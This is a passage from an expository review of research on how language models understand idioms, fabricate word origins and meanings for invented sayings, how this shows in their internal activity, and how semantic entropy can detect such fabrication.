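GPT-4o, the best of the four models overall, scored 91% in English but 73% in Korean. It also rated, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5, how much each idiom's meaning follows from its parts. The last two columns of the table give its average ratings for the idioms it got right and those it got wrong.

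| Language | Accuracy, all idioms | Accuracy, memorised | Accuracy, not memorised | Rating, answered correctly | Rating, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 96% | 90% | 2.69 | 2.09 |
| German | 88% | 92% | 86% | 2.45 | 1.99 |
| Chinese | 91% | 93% | 80% | 2.18 | 1.86 |
| Korean | 73% | 83% | 73% | 1.95 | 1.63 |
| Arabic | 73% | 81% | 74% | 3.17 | 2.78 |
| Turkish | 72% | 86% | 72% | 2.20 | 1.96 |

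The overall accuracy can be higher or lower than both figures beside it because those two columns cover only samples of the idioms suitable for the completion test.

All four models did better on memorised idioms in all six languages, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. But the completion test only checks whether a model knows an idiom's wording. Common idioms appear more often in ordinary writing and in dictionaries, so a model that can finish one has probably also read more explanations of it. GPT-4o also chose the right meaning for 73% of the Korean idioms it couldn't complete. It may have worked these out from their parts, or learned the meanings without the exact words.

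The completion test was also stricter for some models than for others. Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5 passed if the right word was among their five most likely predictions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to produce the word in one of five replies, at a setting that makes replies nearly identical. GPT-4o had the lowest memorisation rate for English, at 67%, and Aya-Expanse the highest, at 80%, but this difference doesn't show that GPT-4o had stored fewer idioms.

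Models did much better when they also saw a sentence containing the idiom. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76% to 92% on a sample of Korean idioms and from 71% to 91% on a sample of Turkish idioms. Supportive text did not help Carrol and Littlemore's readers identify the meanings of unknown idioms. The tests may differ less than these results suggest, because a test-taker can use a sentence to rule out four wrong options without learning from it what the idiom means.

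### Idioms with helpful parts

In every language, GPT-4o and the other three models gave higher ratings to the idioms they had answered correctly. The difference was sometimes tiny. For Turkish idioms, Aya-Expanse's average rating was 3.12 for those it had answered correctly and 3.07 for the rest. Still, the pattern supports the modest conclusion that models do better on idioms whose parts point to the meaning. Kim, Shin and colleagues go further, concluding that models reason from the parts.

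The ratings are weak evidence for that stronger conclusion, because the prompt had already given the models the idioms' meanings. The models' ratings may show a hindsight effect like the one in people's ratings. This effect could explain the difference between the two groups of idioms only if it raised some ratings more than others, and it may have. When GPT-4o had already learned an idiom, the meaning in the prompt matched what it had learned, so it may have rated the link between words and meaning higher. When it had chosen a wrong meaning, the prompt contradicted its answer, so it may have rated the link lower. Prior knowledge would then produce both the correct answers and the higher ratings.

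Researchers could check this by having the model rate false meanings as well, as in Keysar and Bly's experiment. They could also have it guess the meanings of idioms it hasn't memorised, without answers to choose from, and compare its success with that of people who don't know the idioms.

If models do rely on the parts, this could explain both their successes with real idioms and their mistakes with invented ones. A model that interprets "paint a rosy picture" from its words is right because the conventional meaning happens to be close to what the words suggest. The same method produces an equally fluent answer for a saying that has no conventional meaning.

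### Reasoning step by step

Kim, Shin and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model with idioms, as it might if models work out idioms from their parts. They told Qwen2.5, in the language of each idiom, to think step by step before answering. Its accuracy fell in English, German, Chinese and Arabic, and rose in Korean and Turkish, the two languages in which it had done worst. Giving the instruction in English led to higher accuracy in every language except Chinese, but accuracy in German was still lower than with no such instruction.

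QwQ, a related model trained to reason before answering, did better than Qwen2.5 in all six languages, but worse in all six when the researchers made it skip its reasoning. They suggest that training QwQ on mathematics and programming may have caused it to lose some information about idioms, but they didn't test this.

Several explanations for the fall in four languages also remain untested. Step-by-step instructions may lead a model to analyse the words one at a time and reject a meaning it has memorised. That would do most harm in languages where the model has already learned many idioms, which roughly fits the results. The scoring may also have contributed, because it requires all three answers to be right and so penalises a method that makes answers vary more. QwQ's reasoning may help it recall meanings rather than infer them. Reading what the models wrote before they answered would be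 a first step in testing these explanations, although that text may not show how they reached the answer.

### Literal and figurative readings

Older translation systems often took real idioms literally, the opposite of the mistake AI Overviews made with the badger phrase. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied systems that translated English into seven European languages and found that they often translated idioms word for word. When the systems produced a non-literal translation, their internal activity suggested that they were treating the idiom more as a single unit.

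The strongest general-purpose models now tend to make the opposite error, at least in multiple-choice tests. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects other than English. Each idiom appeared in a sentence and a short dialogue that used it figuratively. About 80% of the idioms also appeared in contexts that used them literally. The models chose among the right figurative meaning, the right literal meaning and two wrong meanings.

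The study included three further tests:

- In the recall test, a model saw the idiom without any context and had to choose its figurative meaning.
- In the test with meanings supplied, it saw a figurative use of the idiom together with an English explanation.
- In the bias test, it saw the idiom without context and chose between the correct figurative meaning and the correct literal one. The bias is the percentage of figurative choices minus the percentage of literal ones.

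| Model | Recall | Meaning supplied | Figurative contexts | Literal contexts | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 98% | 96% | 51% | +79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 96% | 91% | 53% | +55 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 79% | 94% | 85% | 52% | +57 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 55% | 81% | 51% | 64% | −2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled nearly all the figurative meanings but was right in only about half of the literal contexts. Native speakers of nine of the languages answered a sample of the same questions and were right in 97% of figurative contexts and 89% of literal ones. On that sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% and 59%. Some of the literal options didn't quite fit the sentences, because the researchers had written those options for the dialogues. But the native speakers saw the same options, so this can't explain most of the gap between them and the model.

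A strong figurative bias is a sensible default for real idioms, since most people who write "kick the bucket" mean "die". It becomes a problem when the context calls for the literal meaning. It might also lead a model to assign a figurative meaning to any phrase that resembles a proverb. The study didn't test this because all its idioms were real, but researchers could easily repeat the bias test with invented phrases.

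Mixtral's bias was almost zero, which may mean it was more balanced, but a model that chose at random or always chose the first option could get the same result. Of the nine models, Mixtral did best in literal contexts and only moderately well in figurative ones.

Almheiri and colleagues treat the recall test as a measure of memorisation and the test that supplies meanings as a measure of reasoning. "Reasoning" overstates what the second test measures, because a model that has been given an idiom's meaning mainly has to find the option that matches it, often in another language. The second test also adds both a context and an explanation, so the improvement over the recall test could come from either.

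The scores for the smaller models are doubtful as well. In the main results, Qwen-3 4B was right 45% of the time when given a sentence and the meaning of a Chinese, Japanese or Russian idiom. An appendix gives 98% for what appears to be the same model and task. A difference that large probably comes from how the researchers collected or scored the answers, so the low scores may not reflect what the model knew about idioms.

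The appendix figures come from an experiment that shifted the internal activity of two small models towards either memorisation or reasoning. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average in both cases. For each language and task, the researchers reported the result from the best of at least 15 places in the model, and choosing the best of that many can produce a small gain by chance.

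Models that can choose an idiom's correct meaning may still translate it too literally, since choosing a meaning is easier than translating a sentence. Kim, Shin and colleagues had two models translate Korean and Turkish sentences with idioms that the models had previously got wrong. The translations were somewhat better when the models received the idiom's meaning from MIDAS than when they received one written by GPT-4o. Receiving the meaning also helped GPT-4o score how well new sentences conveyed an idiom's meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores when it was given the intended meaning and 0.13 when it relied on its own knowledge.

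### Questions about word origins

Tests of word origins are much smaller than tests of idioms. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, includes "What did SOS originally stand for?" The language model GPT-J answered "Save Our Ship". The letters stand for nothing, and radio operators adopted the signal because its Morse code pattern is easy to recognise. Lin, Hilton and Evans call answers like this imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text.

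They found that larger models generally gave fewer true answers, which would be expected if larger models had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. To check whether the questions had confused the models for some other reason, the researchers changed one to three words in each to make it an ordinary trivia question. Larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. These checks suggest that the models were repeating misconceptions and were not just confused by odd wording. However, the checks cover the whole set, and few of its questions concern word origins. The models are also very old now, and some models released soon afterwards did improve with size.

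*Truth Forest* (2023), a later paper on making models more truthful, reports that Llama 2-Chat derived "crap" from a Middle English word "crap" that meant "excrement". The Middle English word was *crappe*, and it meant chaff or other waste. The model didn't mention Thomas Crapper, the Victorian plumber and toilet seller in the popular false story about the word. It seems to have moved the modern meaning back several centuries, a little like the storyteller who made up an old meaning for *checca*.

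Another example comes from *REAL* (2025), which tested a method of adjusting a model's internal activity. The adjusted model produced the claim that "gringo" is commonly believed to come from the Spanish *inglés*, "English". Etymologists usually derive it from *griego*, "Greek", which Spanish speakers also used for unintelligible speech. *Inglés* sounds a little like "gringo" and fits its meaning, so it is the kind of source Rosemeyer looked for when inventing origins for the questionnaire. The best-known false story is instead that the word comes from Mexicans hearing American soldiers sing "Green Grow the Lilacs". When asked what "posh" originally stood for, the adjusted model gave the origin as uncertain and left out the popular story about "port out, starboard home".

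These answers show that models can get an origin wrong without repeating the famous wrong story, but each paper prints too few examples to show how often this happens. The model may also have learned *inglés* from a web page where somebody had proposed it.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about terms that are very unlikely to have any published origin. They combined parts of real terms into new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "pericline circuit", and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked several kinds of questions, including why somebody had chosen the name. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it treated the term as real without expressing enough doubt. A model could therefore guess from the term's parts, as long as it made clear that it was guessing.

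The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated a term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, 14% when asked for a date, 27% when asked for a place and 42% when asked what it meant. Across the models, questions about origins, uses and related terms led to more hallucinations than questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that the first three kinds of question allow more plausible answers. Another possible reason for the result on origins is that a name like "levamisole dermatitis" is easy to explain from its parts, because levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Questions about uses and related terms don't ask about the name.

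Models were slightly more likely to hallucinate about invented terms that closely resembled the real terms they were based on. The correlation was 0.21, and it was positive for all seven models in that analysis. How often models declined to answer about invented terms and names correlated strongly with how often they declined for rare real ones (0.78), but less so for common ones (0.31). A model that invents an origin for a made-up word may therefore do the same for a real word that few people have written about.

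### Copied and newly composed stories

A model that says SOS means "Save Our Ship" is probably repeating a human story, whereas one that explains the name "pericline circuit" must be composing at least part of its answer. Most false origins fall between these two cases, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model copied or composed it.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) sorted other kinds of error by searching the text that models learned from. They separated errors where the text contained the correct fact, errors where it contained a false one or the model took something out of context, and errors where it contained neither. When models recommended software packages that don't exist, the names were often already in the training text, so an answer that looks invented may have been copied. The training text also often contained the right universities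 for US senators when models gave the wrong ones, so a model may make up a false answer even when it was trained on the true one.

Word origins would be harder to sort this way. A good dictionary entry for "posh" may tell the "port out, starboard home" story to reject it, so the same page contains the false story and the correction. Finding a story in the training text also doesn't prove that the model copied it. Two people who know some Latin could independently derive "snob" from *sine nobilitate*, and a model could do the same.

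There appears to be no published study that separates copied origin stories from newly composed ones in this way, although a limited search could have missed one. Such a study could use a model with searchable training text, such as OLMo-7B, which learned from Dolma. The researchers would ask the model about four groups of words, several times each, and tell it that it may say it doesn't know:

| Words | What a false origin would suggest |
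|---|---|
| Real words with a well-known false origin, such as "snob" | Copying, if the model tells the known story |
| Similar real words with no false origin in the training text | Composing |
| Invented words with recognisable parts | Composing, probably from the parts |
| Invented words without recognisable parts | Composing without much help from the parts |

Arbitrary details would be the best evidence of copying. Anyone might notice that *horchata* sounds a bit like "*or, xata*", but the sound of the word doesn't suggest King James I of Aragon or the year 1238. If a model gives those details, it has almost certainly copied the story. The researchers would also need a separate category for stories that a model moves from one expression to another, as AI Overviews may have done when it gave the proverb about the poodle and the pig a biblical origin.

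A more decisive experiment would control the model's training text. Researchers could invent an origin for an obscure real word, with a named baker and a date. They could then train two copies of a small model on the same text, add the story to only one copy's text, and ask both where the word comes from. If only that copy mentions the baker, it has learned the story. If both copies give the same explanation based on the word's parts, that explanation probably didn't depend on the story. The researchers could then change one part of the word and ask again. A newly composed explanation should change to fit the new part, while a copied one might stay the same or disappear.

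It would be useful to ask people the same questions, and also whether they had heard a story before. Most people who say that "snob" comes from *sine nobilitate* presumably heard or read it somewhere. A model that repeats this story is doing what most of them do, whereas a model that composes a new origin is more like the unknown person who first thought of *sine nobilitate*.

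## Inside the model: stored meanings, meanings from parts, and the decision to answer

A model can remember an explanation or compose one on the spot. The two can read alike, but the model may produce them in different ways. If so, its internal activity should differ. When a developer releases a model's weights, researchers can run the model on an idiom, record every number it computes, change some of those numbers and run it again.

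### Layers, attention heads and two kinds of experiment

A language model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers that each adjust them. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute the probability of every possible next token.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. In "he kicked the bucket", attention can add information about "kicked" to the list for "bucket". Attention consists of many attention heads, which work in parallel and can pick up different connections between words. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each token's list separately and seems to hold much of what the model has learned about the world.

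In a knockout experiment, researchers disable one component, such as by replacing its activity with zeros or with its average over many sentences. If the model then stops treating "kicked the bucket" as a reference to death, the component was necessary for that reading. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two sentences and copy a component's activity from one run into the other. If copying from "he kicked the bucket" into "he kicked the container" makes the model give higher probability to words about death, the copied activity carried some of the idiom's meaning.

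### Recalling the words of an idiom

An early study of this kind, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), examined how models recall an idiom's wording. It used 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess from part of the phrase, including "make a mountain out of a molehill" but not "boys will be boys". It tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT, which are much older and smaller than today's chatbots, and counted an idiom as memorised if the model supplied its last word. The larger GPT-2 had memorised 392 of them.

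To see when the word appeared, the researchers converted the numbers at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. For memorised idioms, the word rose to the top of the ranking in the earlier layers, while its probability was still low. In the larger GPT-2, the probability stayed below 10% until about layer 20 of 36. The later layers then raised it sharply, to more than 60% on average. When a model had not memorised an idiom, the word it predicted reached a probability of only about 20%, and these two stages were much less distinct.

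Knockout experiments also suggest that the early layers are important for recalling memorised idioms. Haviv and colleagues took 100 idioms that the smaller GPT-2 had memorised and disabled most of the feed-forward network in up to three neighbouring layers. This often changed the predicted word when the layers were early, but rarely when they were late. Disabling the first layer changed every prediction, but that layer probably matters for almost any sentence.

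When the smaller GPT-2 completed statements of fact correctly, such as one about an actor's native language, it went through the same two stages. Recalling an idiom may be much like recalling a fact. However, the experiment tested only recall of wording. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that models understand idioms better when they can complete them, but a model could supply "molehill" without having learned that the phrase is about exaggeration.

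### Figurative and literal readings in competition

Meaning is harder to measure than wording because no single word shows that a model has understood an idiom. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having models continue sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation of "old" or "sick" suggests the man would die, while "angry" suggests he would kick a real bucket.

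They used 245 idioms that people had judged to have a plausible literal meaning. For each idiom, they had a larger model predict the next word after a figurative paraphrase, such as "He would die because he was so", and a literal one, such as "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative list contains the 20 words that the larger model favoured most after the figurative paraphrase compared with the literal one, and the literal list contains the 20 it favoured most in the opposite comparison. The idiom's figurative and literal scores are the total probabilities that the tested model gives to the words in each list.

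Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2-1B. Oh and colleagues first disabled one part of one layer at a time by replacing its activity at the words of the idiom with its average activity over all the idiom sentences. Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Disabling the feed-forward networks in the first few layers had a similar effect, but from layer 4 onwards, disabling either part changed little.

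The researchers repeated the knockouts on the paraphrases because damage to early layers might make a model worse at understanding anything. Disabling the feed-forward network in layer 0 disrupted the paraphrases too. Disabling the one in layer 1 disrupted the idioms much more than the paraphrases, which suggests that this layer does something particularly important for processing idioms.

They then selected the 20 attention heads whose individual removal most lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. Copying the activity of these heads and of the early feed-forward networks from each idiom sentence into its literal paraphrase raised the figurative score by 0.17 and lowered the literal score by 0.29, on average. Copying randomly chosen components changed both scores by less than 0.01.

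Results varied widely between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative score and 0.58 for the literal one. No score can change by more than 1, so an average rise of 0.17 with a spread this wide means the figurative score fell for some idioms. The selected components therefore carry figurative meaning for many idioms, but not reliably for all of them.

Next, the researchers followed the two readings from the idiom to the end of the sentence. The information can pass through "because", the word after the idiom, or go directly from the idiom to the position where the model predicts the next word. To test the first route, they replaced the activity at "because" with activity from one of the paraphrases. To test the second, they replaced the activity at the idiom and restored the original activity at "because". The table gives the largest changes they found in any layer.

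| Route | Activity copied from | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the route through "because" favours the figurative reading and that the direct route favours the literal one. The evidence for the direct route is fairly good, since supplying a figurative reading there changed the scores much more than supplying a literal one, as we would expect if the route already carried the literal reading. At "because", the two changes were about equally large, although by the same reasoning the literal reading should have changed the scores more. Activity at that word after layer 4 is better evidence, because it resembled the figurative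 paraphrase more than the literal one.

The model also seems to retrieve the figurative meaning when the context calls for the literal one. After a sentence about a vending machine that had swallowed a man's coins, disabling the feed-forward network in layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by 0.33, so the figurative reading must have been present. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then helped fit the interpretation to the context. A weakness at this second step could produce errors like those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recalled nearly all figurative meanings but was right in only about half of the literal contexts. This is speculative, since Gemini is a far larger model and Oh and colleagues did not test it.

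They did repeat the main experiments on two models larger than Llama 3.2-1B (Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and one smaller model (Qwen2.5-0.5B), and found the same general pattern in all of them.

### When there is no stored meaning

These results suggest that a model retrieves a saying's stored meaning in its early layers and otherwise relies on the words. If so, it should interpret an invented saying from its words alone, because it has no stored meaning to retrieve. The rise in the literal score after a knockout looks like an example of this reliance on the words.

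But the literal score measures how much probability the model gives to words that fit someone actually kicking a bucket. AI Overviews gave the badger phrase a new figurative meaning, not a literal one about tongues and animals, and neither of Oh and colleagues' word lists would capture that. The literal reading also only partly replaced the figurative one after the knockout. The figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16, so nearly half of the lost probability went to words on neither list.

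Disabling a component is also different from never having learned an idiom. Oh and colleagues replaced the component's activity with an average over 245 idiom sentences, which may have kept whatever those idioms have in common. They warn that such interventions can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. They also measured only the next word in a sentence the model was given. A user who asks what a saying means gets several sentences of explanation, which may depend on other parts of the model.

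In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) comes a little closer to invented sayings by changing single words in eight English idioms. In Google's Gemma 2-2B, the activity at the end of "That was a piece of cake" soon came to resemble the activity for "That was easy". By layer 4 their similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Versions with a changed word, such as "a slice of cake", stayed below about 0.45. The model therefore did not give the idiom's meaning to every similar phrase. But Gomes chose replacements that should not carry the figurative meaning, so the experiment can't show how often an altered idiom keeps it.

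If models had one general signal for "this is an idiom", a made-up proverb might set it off just by sounding like a proverb. Gomes looked for such a signal in an attention head involved in processing several idioms, and did not find one. The head matched "bucket" strongly with "kicked" (a score of 72) but weakly with "missed" (10), although "missed the boat" is also an idiom. It seems to have learned particular pairs of words, though it also responded to similar words. "Buckets" and "pail" matched "kicked" almost as well, with an average score of 66.

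A loose match like this might let a new saying take on part of an old one's meaning. That would fit Tangermann's search with his own name, in which AI Overviews apparently relied on a well-known line with different words. It would not explain "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", which doesn't closely resemble any well-known idiom. To explain sayings like that, researchers would have to trace how the model builds a new figurative meaning, which none of these experiments did.

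### Recognising a name and declining to answer

Even a complete account of how models interpret sayings would not explain why a model gives an interpretation instead of replying that it doesn't know the saying. The best evidence on that choice comes from questions about people, places and works.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models on thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to separate the models' activity into many simpler signals, most of which are inactive at any one time. Across all four categories, one signal was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones.

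Changing these signals changed the answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" signal's influence made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" signal. Across the whole set of questions, this reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did not reduce them at all.

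The "unknown" signal also interferes with recall. Some attention heads in later layers normally fetch facts connected with a name, such as a player's team. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the signal, these heads attended less to the name. The signals already existed in Gemma 2 before Google trained it as a chatbot, so the chatbot training probably made use of them when it taught the model to decline to answer.

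In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, declining to answer seems to be the default, and signals for familiar people and topics suppress it. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had partly activated the familiarity signals even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him, and the model declined when those signals were weakened enough.

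A model can therefore recognise a name without knowing the answer to the question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) draws the same distinction for Bielik, a family of Polish models. The paper's measure of internal activity could show that a model had never come across "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether it was about to credit the real footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

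Real idioms of unknown origin present the same problem. A model's training data will contain "spill the beans" many times, so any familiarity signal for the phrase should be strong. If that signal makes the model more likely to answer, it will do so for questions about the phrase's meaning, which the model has learned, and its origin, which it may not have. This could be one reason models fabricate histories of real expressions, but it can't explain why they do so for made-up proverbs, which don't appear in the training data.

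Whether a model declines to answer depends on more than familiarity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, studied twelve models with 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a simple classifier read the internal activity before the model had written a word. Given a random real name and a random invented one, the classifier ranked the real one as more familiar 86% to 93% of the time. Yet three of these four models never declined in 1,600 answers each.

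The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on the profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Its training seems to have made it cautious about biographies in particular. A chatbot could likewise be careful about people and still explain any saying a user types in.

Gemma's refusals did respond to familiarity. When Brzezinka shifted the model's activity towards that of unfamiliar names, refusals about 42 well-known athletes rose from 24% to 100%. The opposite shift reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for all of them. Random changes of the same strength produced no refusals and usually turned the output into nonsense. But Brzezinka tested only one model and one kind of question, and used the same athletes to find the direction of the shift.

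### Familiar words in an unfamiliar saying

In at least a few cases, models register that a phrase is unfamiliar even when all its words are familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" signal was active on the film title "20 Angry Men" and the supposed Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", each of which differs from a famous title by only one word. A model that responded only to the individual words might treat an unfamiliar saying such as "You can't lick a badger twice" as familiar and answer confidently.

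Real titles that a model has not met give a less reassuring result. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and recorded how often each signal was active:

| Signal active on the title | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The "unknown" signal was more common in every model, as it should be, but it was missing for between a quarter and nearly half of the songs. Many song titles are everyday phrases, so they resemble sayings more than athletes' names do. That may be why the signals missed some of them, though the researchers did not compare titles made of common words with titles made of uncommon ones. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training text, perhaps as the names of older songs.

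The results for Polish names don't settle the question either. Brzezinka matched real and invented names by length in tokens, but not by how common their parts were. A classifier given only the letters of each name ranked the real name higher 79% of the time, so spelling accounts for some of the apparent familiarity. A model might well treat an invented surname with a common ending as more familiar than one with a rare ending.

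Models may be misled by learned links between particular words rather than by familiarity in general. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models choosing between two names in questions about scientists made fewer mistakes when the wrong name was the more famous one. For one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. If models were drawn to familiar names, it should have risen. The paper attributes the mistakes to learned links between particular names and attributes, such as an award or a field of research, which can override a detail in the question. In the badger phrase, a link between "can't", "twice" and being fooled could have had more influence than the familiarity of any single word.

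A saying might also activate neither signal. In Gemma 2 2B, each was active on less than 1% of the tokens in ordinary web text, so words like "lick" and "twice" would usually activate neither. The model's response would then depend on its default. A model that declines unless something seems familiar would decline. A model that answers unless something seems unfamiliar would explain the saying, even without falsely recognizing it. The experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku don't show which default is more common, and none of them used sayings.

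Researchers could find out by asking a model about real idioms, altered idioms and invented sayings, made of equally common words. They would record the two signals at the end of each expression and note whether the model declined to answer. If the "known" signal was active on the invented sayings, they could weaken it and ask again. If the model then declined, it had answered before partly because of false recognition. If neither signal was active and the model still answered, they should look for the cause in its training.

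### Why training favours an answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would arise in the first stage of training even if the text contained no false statements. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In their test, half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model accepts any statement whose probability is above a certain cutoff. They prove that:

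error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible but wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are, in total, from matching its training text, and is usually small after this stage. If a birthday never appeared in the text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so its error rate at judging dates is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is tiny. The model will therefore be wrong nearly every time it writes that birthday.

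A model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text very poorly, and δ would be large. Imitating the training text well probably leads to errors about sayings too. Dictionaries and websites explain real sayings, and hardly anyone writes an entry to report that a saying doesn't exist, so the training text nearly always gives a meaning after the words "this saying means". A model that imitates this text well will also give a meaning, whether or not it has seen the saying before.

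Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose between two equally knowledgeable models by their scores will therefore prefer the one that always guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average from answering only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

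The idiom tests described earlier give a model even less reason to decline to answer. In Kim, Shin and colleagues' dataset, every expression was real and one of the five options was always correct. A model that assumes every phrase has a conventional meaning loses no points on such a test. It would do badly only on a test that included invented sayings and gave credit for rejecting them.

This argument explains a general tendency to answer, but not why a model gives a particular saying a particular meaning. It is also about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much any company's training rewarded guessing. Still, it fits Brzezinka's finding that a model can register that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions about real and invented sayings, penalising fabricated meanings in only one copy. If the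 penalised copy declined to answer more often while its familiarity signals stayed the same, the training would have changed how the model responds to unfamiliar sayings without changing its ability to recognise them.

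## Detecting invented explanations from the model's own uncertainty

A model that makes up a fact will often make up a different one when the user asks again. For example, a chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. A program can therefore look for fabrication by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. This method doesn't require the right answer, which helps with obscure sayings that may have no dictionary entry.

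### How semantic entropy works

Comparing the exact wording of the answers would be misleading, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all say the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues compare meanings instead. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues collected ten answers.
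2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers, *p*, and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups.

H is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning, and reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, if no two do. A more complex version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, but it performed about equally well.

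In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, all much weaker than current ones. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and the best of three other methods averaged 0.70.

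These scores count every wrong answer, but the measure is meant to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. The University of Oxford (2024) quotes Farquhar on this limit: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

### A fake proverb and an unknown birthday

Suppose a program asks a model three questions, ten times each. The numbers here are illustrative:

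| Question | Ten answers | H |
|---|---|---|
| What does this common idiom mean? | All ten give the same meaning | 0 |
| What does this proverb mean? (It is made up) | Nine give one meaning, one gives another | 0.33 |
| When was this obscure person born? | Ten different dates | 2.30 |

For the proverb, H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. A program that flagged every answer with an entropy above 1 would catch the invented birthdays but accept the invented proverb as reliable. The guesses at a birthday scatter because nothing in a person's name favours one date over another. The guesses at the proverb's meaning converge because its words favour some meanings, and the program gives the model the same words each time. People can converge in the same way, as Skoufaki's learners tended to do with transparent idioms.

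*Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates the general problem with two questions, one on a subject the model has learned a lot about and one on a subject it has learned little about. For each question, the model gives five answers that all have the same meaning, so the entropy is zero both times, even if all five answers to the second question are wrong. The same could happen with a common idiom and a made-up proverb.

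The argument about the proverb could fail in two ways. Some invented sayings suggest more than one meaning, and AI Overviews gave more than one for "the bicycle eats first". The grouping may also be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the program separated answers with a full date from one with only the year, and so flagged an essentially correct answer. Explanations of sayings are usually several sentences long, and one will often mention a detail that another leaves out. Strict grouping could therefore produce high entropy for a made-up proverb, but it would do the same for a real idiom such as "spill the beans".

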